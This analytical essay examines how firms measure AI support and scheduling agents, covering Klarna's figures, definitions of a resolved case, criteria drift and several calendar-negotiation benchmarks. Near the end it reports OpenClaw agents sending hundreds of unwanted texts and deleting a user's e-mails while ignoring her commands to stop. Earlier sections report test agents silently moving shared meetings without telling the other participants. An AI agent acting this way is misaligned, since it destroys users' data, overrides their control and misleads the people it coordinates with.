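Most of the figures companies use to judge their support agents count a customer who believes a false answer as a success. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, has published such figures since February 2024, a month after its AI assistant began answering customers. OpenAI says the assistant runs on its technology and also handles refunds and returns.

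### Klarna's first month

FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the company's announcement. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to the company, customers resolved their issues in less than 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction was "on par" with human agents. Klarna equated the assistant's work with that of 700 full-time agents and expected a gain of $40 million, as Fortune (2024) reported.

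All these figures can look good while the assistant gives wrong answers. The share of chats shows how often the assistant answered, and it may include people who wanted an employee and couldn't find one. A quick wrong answer lowers the time per chat as much as a quick right one. The time can also fall when customers give up, if the company counts their abandoned chats.

The figure of 700 agents measures volume, so a customer who has to ask the same question three times makes the assistant look more productive. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 11 minutes. Spending 11 minutes on each of 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, or some 2,600 employees working 160 hours a month. A staff of 700 could spend only about three minutes on each chat. Both numbers may still be right, because support staff often handle several chats at once and the 11 minutes may include waiting.

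The 25% fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence of quality, and Klarna attributed it to greater accuracy. The Decoder reported it as a 25% fall in the error rate, but fewer repeat enquiries don't necessarily mean fewer errors, because customers also stop writing when they believe a wrong answer or lose patience. The percentage also doesn't show how common repeat enquiries were. Falls from 20 to 15 per 100 customers and from 4 to 3 are both 25% drops.

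A chatbot can match employees' satisfaction score just because it gets easier questions. Suppose employees satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 70% of those with hard ones. If they get equal numbers of both, they average 80%. A chatbot that gets only easy questions and satisfies 80% of those customers has the same score, although employees would have satisfied 90% of them.

Customers also tend to rate a chat as soon as it ends, before they know whether the answer was right. Moffatt might have given Air Canada's chatbot the top rating on the day he booked. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the people playing customers likewise approved of most failed runs.

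### Counting a case as resolved

Companies often combine such signals into a resolution rate, the share of cases that the agent settled. The rate depends heavily on how the company defines "settled". Suppose the travel firm's agent gets 100 refund chats in a month and hands 20 of them to a person. In 57 of the other 80, it gives the right answer and does what it promised. In another 11, it gives a wrong answer that the customer believes. Of the remaining 12 customers, 5 give up and 7 write again within a week. When the agent asks whether it has solved the problem, 30 customers click "yes", including 3 who believed a wrong answer.

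| The firm counts a chat as resolved if | Resolved chats | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| no person took over | 80 | 23 |
| no person took over and the customer didn't write again within a week | 73 | 16 |
| the customer confirmed it | 30 | 3 |
| a reviewer found the answer and the action correct | 57 | 0 |

The same work can give a resolution rate from 30% to 80%, depending on how the firm counts. The firm could raise the first figure just by hiding the button that calls a person, because some customers who would have pressed it will give up instead. Asking customers for confirmation misses 30 good answers, since many people close the window once they have what they need. The reviewer's count is the best of the four, but a person has to review every chat, so a firm that has given up routine review can use it only on a sample.

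Leaving out the 20 chats that went to a person would raise the reviewer's figure from 57% to 71%. The higher figure fairly describes the chats the agent didn't hand off, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many staff the firm still needs.

The length of the waiting period before a case counts as resolved also matters. A customer who is wrongly told in March that she can cancel her August trip free of charge may not discover the mistake until summer. If she then phones instead of writing, the firm may never connect the call with the chat. Moffatt applied for his refund six days after talking to Air Canada's chatbot. With a three-day waiting period, the airline would have counted the chat as resolved unless it had linked his phone call to it. A firm that pays its supplier for each resolved case should define "resolved" in the contract.

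### More people and more automation at Klarna

In 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption* reports that he wanted customers to know "there will always be a human if you want". Under an initiative called "always human", employees would handle the harder complaints, and Klarna would rely less on outsourced staff.

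One reading is that automation had failed and Klarna was retreating. The analyst Kate Leggett told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an agent that couldn't handle complicated questions. She also said Klarna lost institutional knowledge when it laid off support staff. Klarna disputed that service had suffered. In early 2025 it reported "no drop in consumer satisfaction", and later that year it again said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. It also cited a company-wide net promoter score of 73, which is the share of customers who would warmly recommend a company minus the share who would not. That score includes people who have never needed support, so it is weak evidence about the assistant.

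Klarna may instead have been dividing the work, with the assistant answering routine questions and people handling the rest. Automation continued. GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Siemiatkowski was crediting the assistant with the work of more than 853 full-time agents and $60 million in savings. The company as a whole had shrunk from 5,500 to 3,000 people in the two years before June 2025.

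The division of labour fits these facts better, but the admission still stands. In 2024 Klarna presented the assistant's success largely as speed and labour saved. A year later it had added the condition that customers who want a person can reach one, which none of its earlier figures had measured. The rise from 700 to 853 doesn't show whether quality improved, because 22% more chats of the same quality would have produced the same increase.

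In 2026 Klarna went back to emphasizing costs. In February it illustrated its "AI-enabled productivity" with revenue of $1.24 million per employee and a headcount 49% lower than in 2022. Neither number changes when a customer gets a wrong answer, and neither includes outsourced agents. The same month Siemiatkowski predicted that Klarna would have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, mostly because it would not replace people who leave. He expected jobs built on "human connection" to survive, but his examples in Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* were employees who deal with companies such as Nike and Shein, not those who help shoppers with problems.

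Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* identifies the kind of harm that its productivity figures leave out. The policy of Klarna's banking subsidiary defines "customer outcome risk" as conduct that harms customers, including misleading communications. The report also states that the company has set no outcome-oriented targets for business conduct. Its support teams may well have internal accuracy targets, but outsiders can't compare those with the $60 million.

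In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a different product, a personal assistant that shops, makes bookings and handles e-mail for its users. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* says the assistant drafts e-mail replies for the user to approve. The user therefore routinely reviews the replies and decides what counts as a good one, which is easier for her than judging an answer about Klarna's own rules.

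### A survey of employers that rehired

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, like Klarna, reversed course. In 2025 it replaced more than 40 customer service staff with an AI voice bot, but the bot couldn't handle the job, calls increased, and the bank withdrew the job cuts, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Begin to Rehire Following AI Job Cuts*. The problem showed in the number of calls, but the bot might have looked successful if the bank had counted only the calls it answered.

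The most widely quoted figure on such reversals comes from the staffing firm Robert Half, which surveyed more than 2,000 US hiring managers. Fortune (2026) dates the study to April 2026. Two Robert Half publications report the result differently. In *The AI hiring paradox*, 3 in 10 of all employers cut positions after introducing AI and later restored them. In *Navigating the AI era*, the figure is 3 in 10 of those "who eliminated positions", a much smaller group.

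The research firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced their staff in the move to AI, TechSpot reports. If the same share of Robert Half's employers had made cuts, the narrower reading of its American figure would mean that 6% of all employers cut and rehired. The broader reading would be impossible, because more employers would have restored jobs than had cut them. This is only a rough check, because the two surveys asked different people. A similar Canadian survey by Robert Half makes the narrower reading somewhat more likely. It found that 34% of managers who had eliminated positions later restored them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

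Robert Half also has an interest in the answer, since it earns money when employers hire. Its *AI in recruiting* presents the survey results beside an offer of staffing services, although an independent research firm conducted the surveys. Rehiring doesn't prove that the AI's work was bad, since managers in Canada cited growing demand as often as an unexpected need for oversight and quality control (38% each).

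In the American survey, 38% of the managers who had rehired gave unexpected oversight or quality control as a reason. The only more common reason IBTimes UK lists is the loss of institutional knowledge (40%). Some of these managers may have been careless, while others may have thought it sensible to write down what the job required before seeing what an AI system would do with it.

### Criteria drift

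In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues described a difficulty they named criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their idea of what the criteria should be.

The researchers had built EvalGen, a program that helps people set up automatic checks of a language model's output. It suggests criteria, which the user can change. It then writes several possible checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those marks.

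Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They worked with 100 tweets. GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each tweet and described each one in a sentence. The model had been instructed not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant hadn't thought about whether to let the model list Nike when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

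People also meant different things by the same words. All nine had a criterion against hashtags, and EvalGen gave two of them an identical check that looked for the # sign. One of the two was happy to see "Nike" without the sign, so the check matched that person's grades. The other didn't want "Nike" in the list at all, and more grading could not have fixed a check that looked only for the sign. When asked whether the finished checks agreed with their grades, the nine gave an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

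Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the specific outputs they were judging. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover their students' common mistakes.

A study of nine developers working on one small task can't establish such a general claim, and it didn't follow anyone into daily use. Some criteria also don't depend on what the model produces. If a booking qualifies for a £90 refund, that amount is correct whatever the agent writes, which is why final-state grading works for tasks like this. The claim is much more convincing for tone, completeness and what to do in unusual cases, and a firm's first list is likely to include few criteria for these.

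The two participants who loosened their criterion from "all" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model and lowered the standard to a level it could meet. The study has no independent measure of quality that could show which happened.

Later work gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbot answers in several rounds and grew more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. They confused one criterion with another, and tended to trust an answer more when it had more references, even if those references were irrelevant or made up, like Deloitte's false footnotes.

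*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tested how changes in raters' standards affect measured progress. Participants rated research ideas in two waves, and their standards shifted in between. A system tuned to the first wave's standards could therefore seem to improve or get worse just because the raters had changed. One correction was to subtract the change in each person's ratings of control ideas from that person's later ratings of the AI's ideas. An office can adapt this method with little effort by having reviewers regrade the same twenty old replies every few months. Any shift in those scores comes from the reviewers rather than the agent.

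Two projects try to find missing criteria systematically. Attune, the tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives scoring rules by comparing outputs to find what those with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest. The rules have to cover every output, including odd ones, and they become more complicated as the outputs become more varied. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the LLM judge fixed and examines the written criteria it receives. It also identifies the evidence shown to the judge as a source of error that better wording can't fix. For example, a judge that sees only the agent's e-mail can't check whether £90 is the right refund.

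### "Reply helpfully about refunds"

The travel firm might start with an instruction to reply helpfully about refunds. Its bookkeeper and its most generous adviser could read the same reply and disagree about whether it passes, and a program couldn't check it at all. A first list of usable criteria might look like this:

1. The amount follows the terms in force on the day of booking and the customer's statutory rights.
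2. The e-mail and the payment system show the same amount, and the money goes back to the original card.
3. The e-mail explains how the agent calculated the amount.
4. The e-mail promises nothing about other bookings.
5. The agent passes the case to a person if the customer mentions an injury, a death or a legal claim.

The £180 refund fails the first criterion. A program can check the second criterion completely, and the first in ordinary cases if it has the price and the dates. The third and fourth require a person or an LLM to read the output. An LLM judge is cheaper, but the firm should first test whether it applies the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a judge kept its verdict in 68% to 83% of cases after the meaning of the criterion was reversed.

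Then a customer writes on a Tuesday that she can't make Saturday's boat trip and asks what the firm can do. The agent refunds £90, shows the calculation and promises nothing else, so the reply meets all five criteria. But the terms also let customers change the date for free up to three days before departure. She could have moved her trip to June without losing the other £90 she paid, and the firm would have kept the booking. The firm needs a sixth criterion requiring the agent to offer any free date change before it pays a refund. Nobody thought of this beforehand because the list was about getting refunds right, and this customer hadn't asked for a refund.

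Another case changes the meaning of an existing criterion. A family of four has paid £720 for a trip. Four days before it, one child falls ill, but the others still want to go. The agent refunds £90, half the price of one place. The first criterion requires the refund to follow the terms, but the terms refer only to cancelling "a booking", and this booking is going ahead, so on a strict reading the family gets nothing.

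The firm should set the rule by asking what consumer law requires and whether it can resell a single place at short notice. It may find that its agent has already paid £90 in a dozen such cases. That may be a good rule, but if the firm adopts it without checking, the agent's habit becomes company policy without anyone having really chosen it. Once the firm has decided, somebody should add the rule to the terms, where customers can also read it, and regrade the earlier replies. If the rule gives customers more than the agent paid, the firm owes some families money they don't know about.

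## Calendar agents that book the meeting but serve the user badly

The travel firm's agent also books calls between customers and the firm's advisers. The obvious criterion is that each call appears in both calendars at the same time, which a program can check. Every booking would pass this check even if an adviser who sells best in the morning got all her calls at half past four.

Microsoft's May 2026 test, *SocialReasoning-Bench*, measures what this criterion leaves out. In its calendar tasks, an agent manages one person's calendar for a day and answers a meeting request from another person's agent.

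### What a time slot is worth

The agent starts with a value between 0 and 1 for each slot in the day, showing how much its user would like to meet then. The requester's agent has the opposite values, so the slot that suits the user best suits the requester worst. At least three slots are free on both calendars. The requester's agent always opens by proposing a time that clashes with something in the user's calendar, and the two agents then have at most ten rounds to agree on another.

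Outcome optimality measures the result as the share of the available value that the agent secured for its user:

outcome optimality = (v(booked) − v(worst)) / (v(best) − v(worst))

where v is a slot's value to the user, and the best and worst slots come only from those free on both calendars. Suppose the adviser and a customer are both free at 10:00, 13:00 and 16:30, which are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the adviser. A call at 13:00 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.57. A call at 10:00 scores 1 and a call at 16:30 scores 0.

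The score measures how well the agent bargained, but not how much harm a bad slot does. If the three times were worth 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, a call at 16:30 would still score 0, although the adviser would hardly care which time they got.

An agent can also get a good slot by luck, for instance by accepting a first offer that happens to suit its user. Microsoft therefore added a second score, due diligence, which measures how the agent reached the result. A program compares each of the agent's decisions with what a simple, competent negotiator would have done in the same position. This negotiator gathers the relevant information before acting, starts by proposing a time that suits its user, and concedes only when the better options have failed. If three of an agent's five decisions match, its due diligence score is 0.6.

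In Microsoft's examples, GPT-4.1's performance varied from run to run. In one run, it proposed the user's favourite slot, refused a time that clashed and then held out for the second-best slot. In another, it started just as well but soon gave in and ended up with a poor time. In the worst run, it accepted the first proposal without checking the calendar and double-booked its user.

### Nearly every meeting booked, mostly at poor times

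Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the requester every time. The agents booked nearly all the meetings, but their average outcome was below the 0.5 that an agent would average by picking one of three evenly spaced slots at random. They did even worse in the other half of the test, where they bought a product and usually paid close to the highest price their user would accept.

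Explicit instructions helped some models. When Microsoft added a few sentences telling the agents to consult every available source and push for the best result, GPT-5.4's calendar score rose by 0.21. If each meeting had three possible slots, evenly spaced in score, that gain would equal getting the next better slot in about two of every five meetings. GPT-4.1 barely improved with the same instructions, so a firm can't assume they will work with its own model.

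Most calendar runs were still robust, which by Microsoft's definition means that both scores were at least 0.5. The share ranged from 63% for GPT-4.1 to 90% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model's average can be low even when most of its runs are robust, because a run needs only 0.5 on each score to qualify. If 63% of runs scored 0.5 and the rest scored 0, the average would be only about 0.32. Gemini 3 Flash's average can't have been far below the midpoint, because 90% of its runs scored at least 0.5, which puts the average at 0.45 or higher.

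Results got worse when the requester's agent was hostile and tried to manipulate the outcome.

A likely reason for the poor outcomes is that developers train assistants to be agreeable. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, argue that the habits that make an assistant pleasant, such as openness and eagerness to agree, also make it a weak representative. They trained a small model on an adapted version of the calendar tasks and compared it with a version trained only to haggle over prices. The price-trained version booked a meeting in 92% of its runs, but 63% of all its runs scored zero. The calendar-trained version booked a meeting in only 74% of its runs, but the share of all its runs that scored zero was lower, at 35%.

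In this version of the test, a run without a meeting scores zero, the same as the worst slot, so the meetings themselves improved more than it appears. Of the meetings that took place, the share scoring zero fell from about 60% to about 12%. The drawback was that a quarter of the requests ended with no meeting. The travel firm would prefer even the worst slot to no meeting, because an adviser can still sell a holiday at half past four.

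Larger models scored reasonably well on the adapted tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.70, GPT-4.1 0.67, GPT-5.2 0.64 and GPT-5.1 0.57. GPT-4.1, the oldest of these, had averaged less than 0.5 in Microsoft's original test, so the difference must come from the set-up. This supports the criticism in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a rival test, that scores depend on the language model playing the other side. The rival test gives the other side fixed, scripted economics instead. The exact averages are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would perform against those it meets in practice, although the gap between booking a meeting and booking a good one appears in both sets of results.

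### Bargaining with a colleague

Users should not always want a high score. The two sides have opposite values, so their scores always add up to 1. If the 13:00 slot scores 0.57 for the adviser, it scores 0.43 for the person she is meeting. If everyone in an office had an equally skilled agent, the average score would be 0.5 however hard the agents bargained. A firm that gives all its staff the same agent therefore gains nothing overall by making it pushier in internal meetings, and it would probably pay for more messages.

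People's real scheduling preferences are rarely opposite. Two colleagues may both hate eight o'clock on a Monday and both like eleven, and the most useful thing an agent can do is find the eleven o'clock slot. A test that gives the two people opposite preferences can't show whether an agent would find a time they both like.

Microsoft acknowledges some of this in its list of limitations, noting that pushing too hard for a time with a senior executive may damage a valuable relationship and that compromise is sometimes the right result. The test also treats every meeting as a separate encounter, so an agent gets no credit for remembering that the other person gave way last week. When the meeting is with a customer, the adviser's favourite slot is no use if the customer misses the call.

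Still, compromise requires both sides to give way sometimes. A single call at 16:30 may be a reasonable favour, but if the adviser's outcome optimality averages 0.1 over twenty calls with the same colleague, she is doing all the favours. Outcome optimality seems more useful as an average over many bookings than as a pass mark for each one. With colleagues, a sensible rule might be to protect a few fixed times absolutely and aim for roughly even results on the rest. With a supplier who wants to present a new product, the agent can push as hard as possible for the adviser's preferred time.

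### Five calendars that no agent sees whole

With more than two people, agents often fail to book the meeting at all. *CalBench*, a test from Stanford University (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), gave five agents a private calendar each, with 16 slots. The agents had to schedule five meetings one after another, each involving three of the five agents. The researchers built each of the 90 tasks around a hidden solution, so it was always possible to schedule all five meetings.

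The calendars were between 60% and 100% full, mostly with errands. Some errands could not be moved, and moving any of the others carried a penalty. The penalty was the same for every move in half of the tasks, and was 1, 2 or 3 in the other half. For each meeting, the agents first exchanged messages. Agents outside the meeting could then move their own entries if somebody had asked them to. Finally, each of the three participants' agents entered the meeting in its own calendar without seeing what the others entered. The meeting counted only if all three agents had chosen the same slot and all earlier meetings still matched across calendars.

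Seven models scheduled between about 77% and 93% of their meetings. The table gives results for the harder half of the tasks, where costs varied. Excess cost is how much more an agent gave up than it would have in the lowest-cost schedule, which a solver computed from all five calendars. Uneven burden is how far an agent's excess cost typically was from its group's average. Leakage estimates how much the other agents learned about an agent's calendar, measured in slots, beyond the five that the researchers regard as necessary.

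| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Uneven burden | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

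The models scheduled similar shares of their meetings but differed widely in excess cost. GPT-5.4 Mini was within half a percentage point of Llama 4 Maverick on meetings scheduled, but its excess cost was six times as high. Across both halves of the test, agents booked all three of their meetings in 358 of 630 cases, and in 26.3% of these they still gave up more than the solver's schedule required. Some of this excess is a transfer between agents rather than waste, though that matters little to the person whose afternoon was rearranged. The measure compares each agent with its own share of the solver's schedule, so one agent's extra cost may have saved another agent the same amount.

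Sending more messages didn't reliably lower the cost. In the harder tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro sent 3.2 messages per meeting and GPT-5.4 Mini sent 3.4, but their results were very different.

### Privacy and coordination

In the table, the models that leaked more almost always scheduled more meetings too. The pattern is looser in the easier half of the test, and seven models playing in mixed groups are too few to establish a rule. But one would expect this pattern, since agents have to reveal something about their calendars to find a time that works for everyone.

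Simple programs with no language model show the same conflict more clearly. In one, every participant's program sends the cost of each slot to the organiser's program, which picks the slot with the lowest total. It scheduled every meeting in both halves of the test, using two messages per meeting. Its excess cost in the harder tasks was 0.32, lower than that of all but one of the language models. Two other programs that revealed almost nothing scheduled only 46 to 63% of their meetings.

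If a travel firm's five employees don't mind sharing their calendars with the office system, an ordinary scheduling program is probably better than five agents writing to each other. Agents are more useful when the other party is a hotel or customer that wouldn't share a whole calendar.

An agent can also withhold information that the others need. GPT-5.4 Mini told the other agents when it was free at least as often as the other models did, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues examined, compared with 29.2% for the other models. Without knowing its costs and constraints, its partners had little basis for sharing the burden fairly. The researchers found these mentions with text-matching rules that missed about a third of them, but the gap is too large for those misses to explain.

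The agents were told not to reveal exact costs and to describe difficulty only in general terms, so GPT-5.4 Mini could have told the others, without breaking a rule, that the three o'clock appointment would be hard to move. Llama 4 Maverick leaked the least in the harder tasks and also had the most even burden, which suggests that an agent can be both discreet and fair. Nobody else needs to know that the appointment is a clinic visit, and the researchers found no agent that revealed such a description in the 90 tasks. In an earlier set of games, only 35 of 36,858 messages did.

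### One entry that doesn't match

In the same earlier games, in which all five agents used the same model, agents sometimes made room for a new meeting by moving an old one in their own calendar without telling the other participants. This failure is easy to miss in a real office. Zou and colleagues counted 74 such cases in 504 games.

Suppose the travel firm's adviser has a planning call with a hotel manager and a coach driver on Thursday at 14:00, and each of the three has an agent. A customer asks for the same time. The adviser's agent moves the call to Friday at 10:00 in her calendar and gives the customer the Thursday slot, but the hotel manager and the driver still have the call on Thursday. The driver's agent turns down a job for that hour. On Thursday the hotel manager and the driver wait for the adviser while she talks to the customer, and on Friday she is alone on the call.

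None of the three calendars contains an overlap, so the error would show up only if someone compared them. It may also spread before Thursday. If the hotel manager's agent now schedules a kitchen inspection around the planning call, the inspection will depend on a time that one participant has already abandoned, and correcting the call may mean moving the inspection too. In one of the test's games, an agent moved a single meeting on its own, which caused three rounds in a row to fail.

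Ordinary calendar software prevents part of this, because when the organiser moves a shared invitation, every participant's copy moves too. The risk is greater when agents agree on a time by e-mail and each writes its own entry. A person or program then has to compare the entries after every change. *CalBench* does this automatically at the end of each round, but three separate businesses usually have nothing similar.

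### Honest agents that fail together

In *CalBench*, each agent talked and decided in fixed phases. Chugh, Singh and colleagues removed most of that structure in a University of Washington paper, *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026). They ran agents on OpenClaw, the free software behind the attack on Shambaugh, and gave them calendars, messaging tools and goals but no rules for talking to each other. All the agents were honest, and any of them could have solved the problem alone if it had seen every calendar. In one setup GPT-5.4 ran all the agents, and in the other Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agent of the person in the middle, a fictional Professor Alvarez.

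In the first scenario, each student wants a half-hour meeting with Alvarez. With one student, GPT-5.4 agents always booked the meeting when each conversation had its own memory, but they needed an average of 162 messages for a task that takes only a handful. After agreeing on a time, they kept thanking each other and reconfirming it. With five students, the success rate fell to 60%. Alvarez's agent typically assigned slots in the order requests arrived, and when a later student could only make a time that was already taken, it refused the request instead of asking the earlier student to move.

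The travel firm's agent could easily do the same with customers. A retired couple who can talk at any time might write first and get Tuesday at 12:30. A nurse who is free only during that lunch break writes an hour later and gets nothing, even though each reply is polite and correct by itself.

In the second scenario, Alvarez has to find one time for a staff meeting with several teaching assistants. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran the professor's agent with a separate memory for each conversation, it failed in all ten runs with three assistants, and again with five and with seven. While writing to one assistant, it had no access to what the others had told it. Sometimes it never settled on a time, and sometimes it confirmed a time with every assistant, but not the same time for all of them.

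With one shared memory for all conversations, the success rate with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so a difference between 80% and 90% means little, but this jump is far too big for chance. The fix is also easy, and a deployer should find out whether its scheduling agent shares memory across conversations. But with shared memory, the professor's agent began sending students updates about other people's meetings, and in some runs a student's agent mistook an existing appointment with an adviser for the new meeting with Alvarez and altered it.

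Chugh and colleagues then put the staff-meeting agents in a group chat. This cut the number of messages by a factor of 20 to 25 with GPT-5.4 alone and by a factor of 3 to 10 with Claude Opus 4.8 in the middle. Success did not improve as reliably, because new messages arrive while an agent is writing its reply. In the paper's illustration, Alice proposes Tuesday, Bob accepts, and Cara asks for Wednesday. By the time Bob has agreed to Wednesday, Cara has gone back to Tuesday, and Alice is writing to everyone that Wednesday is the preferred day. This also happens to people in busy e-mail threads, but someone usually settles it by phone.

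The paper's remedy is a "social harness", a layer of software between agents that belong to different people. It would verify who each agent represents, deliver messages in a reliable order, filter out invalid ones, enforce shared rules for a task and keep records for settling disputes. For scheduling, the rules might set who speaks next, how many people the meeting needs, who may postpone it and when to stop writing. The paper reports no test of this design. Its diagnosis is more convincing than the full remedy, because a fixed speaking order and a rule to stop after confirmation would address much of what went wrong among the honest agents, and an office could adopt both without new infrastructure.

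### Learning what the user wants

*SocialReasoning-Bench* gives the agent the user's value for each time slot. Few people could write down those values for their own week, so a real agent has to work out their preferences from the meetings they have accepted and declined.

*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with *CalConflictBench*, which follows ten employees of two organisations, all fictional, through a year. Each employee has hidden priorities that depend on their job, such as deadlines or duties to junior staff. At each of 104 points in the year, the agent sees five overlapping events and must accept exactly one. It also sees the employee's correct choices in up to twenty earlier conflicts.

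GPT-5 chose wrongly in 35% of the decisions, compared with 80% for guessing, so it clearly had some ability to judge which meetings matter. But it learned little about the individual user. Its error rate was only about 9% lower, in relative terms, in the last quarter of the year than in the first, and several other models got slightly worse. In tests with a smaller model, longer histories didn't reliably help either.

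The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep up to ten short notes about the user's priorities and revise them during the year. Its error rate fell from 45% to 12%, and its errors became much rarer as the year went on. The list alone helped little, since the untrained model still had a 41% error rate with it. Ordinary training on example decisions, without the list, lowered the rate to 27%. This suggests that part of the improvement came from learning how conflicts generally turn out in this artificial world, because the same generator produced the training and test calendars. A real person's calendar would probably be harder to manage.

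The paper's example shows how artificial the conflicts can be. James Carter, an invented doctoral student, must choose among five events on a Friday afternoon, and the correct answer is an equipment check from 14:32 to 14:40. He has to decline a reading group that starts at 14:38 and lasts more than an hour, although a real student would go to both and arrive at the reading group two minutes late.

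In a second, more everyday example, a doctor's appointment overlaps with a meeting about a moderately serious technical incident. GPT-5 kept the appointment. Qwen3-32B chose the meeting on the grounds that a medical visit is "generally reschedulable". But colleagues can cover for someone at an incident meeting and send notes afterwards, while a new appointment may take weeks to get. The calendar entry includes none of this, and Li and colleagues point out that it also won't show that somebody is exhausted or can't face another meeting that day.

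In the test, the agent learns after each conflict what the user would have chosen, which makes the task easier than scheduling without review. In an office where the agent accepts meetings alone, the calendar gradually fills with the agent's own decisions. If it books the adviser's calls at half past four and she attends without complaint because the customer is expecting her, the record looks the same as if she liked late calls. The agent then books the next call at half past four too, and each one adds to the apparent evidence that she prefers that time.

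A deployer can avoid this by keeping the user's own choices separate from the agent's bookings and having the agent learn only from the user's choices. The deployer could also ask the adviser once a month to mark which calls came at a bad time. Her answers may change as she sees more weeks, much as people's grading criteria shift while they grade, but they would still reflect her own preferences.

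### No public case of a bad calendar

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of a calendar agent that kept booking its user into bad times or damaged other people's schedules. In the closest cases, OpenClaw agents mishandled text messages and e-mail. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes what happened to Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who had used the program to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to his text messages, it sent more than 500 to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. Later that month, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of e-mails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, and ignored her commands to stop until she intervened physically, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*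 (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary.

The lack of a calendar case is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because they are easy to miss. Boyd and Yue noticed their agents' errors at once because 500 messages and a vanishing inbox are hard to overlook. But a person with too many late calls has a tiring month and may blame the customers, and a nurse who couldn't get a lunchtime appointment books her holiday elsewhere.

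## Sampling, automatic checks and human reviewers

Companies find errors such as a wrong refund or a month of badly timed calls sooner if they look for them. A company that has stopped routine review can have a person read a sample of the agent's work, have software check every action, or do both.

### What a 2% sample finds

Suppose a large company's agent sends 10,000 replies a day and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer reads a random 2%, which is 200 replies. On average, she finds two of the 100 wrong replies, and the other 98 go uncorrected. She finds none on about 13% of days (0.98^100), because each wrong reply has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample.

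Sampling is therefore a poor way to correct individual replies. It is much more useful if the reviewer finds out why the two replies were wrong, because the company can then search for others with the same fault without reading everything.

Rare errors can go undetected for a long time. An error that affects 1 reply in 2,000 occurs five times a day at this company, and the chance that the day's sample contains at least one case is about 10% (1 − 0.98 to the fifth power). After a week, the chance that at least one case has been sampled is about 50%, and by then 35 customers have received the error. The table shows how quickly the chance of catching an error with a daily sample of 200 falls as errors get rarer.

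| Error rate | Wrong replies a day | Chance that the day's sample contains one | Chance that 300 random replies are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 87% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 18% | 74% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 10% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2% | 97% |

The last column shows why a sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If 1% of all replies are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain no errors about one time in twenty. The usual statistical convention is to rule out an error rate only if it would produce such a sample less often than that, so 300 correct replies leave open any error rate up to about 1%. In general, if all n sampled replies are correct, the upper limit is about 3/n. Lowering the limit to 1 in 2,000 takes 6,000 sampled replies with no errors, or thirty days of this company's sampling.

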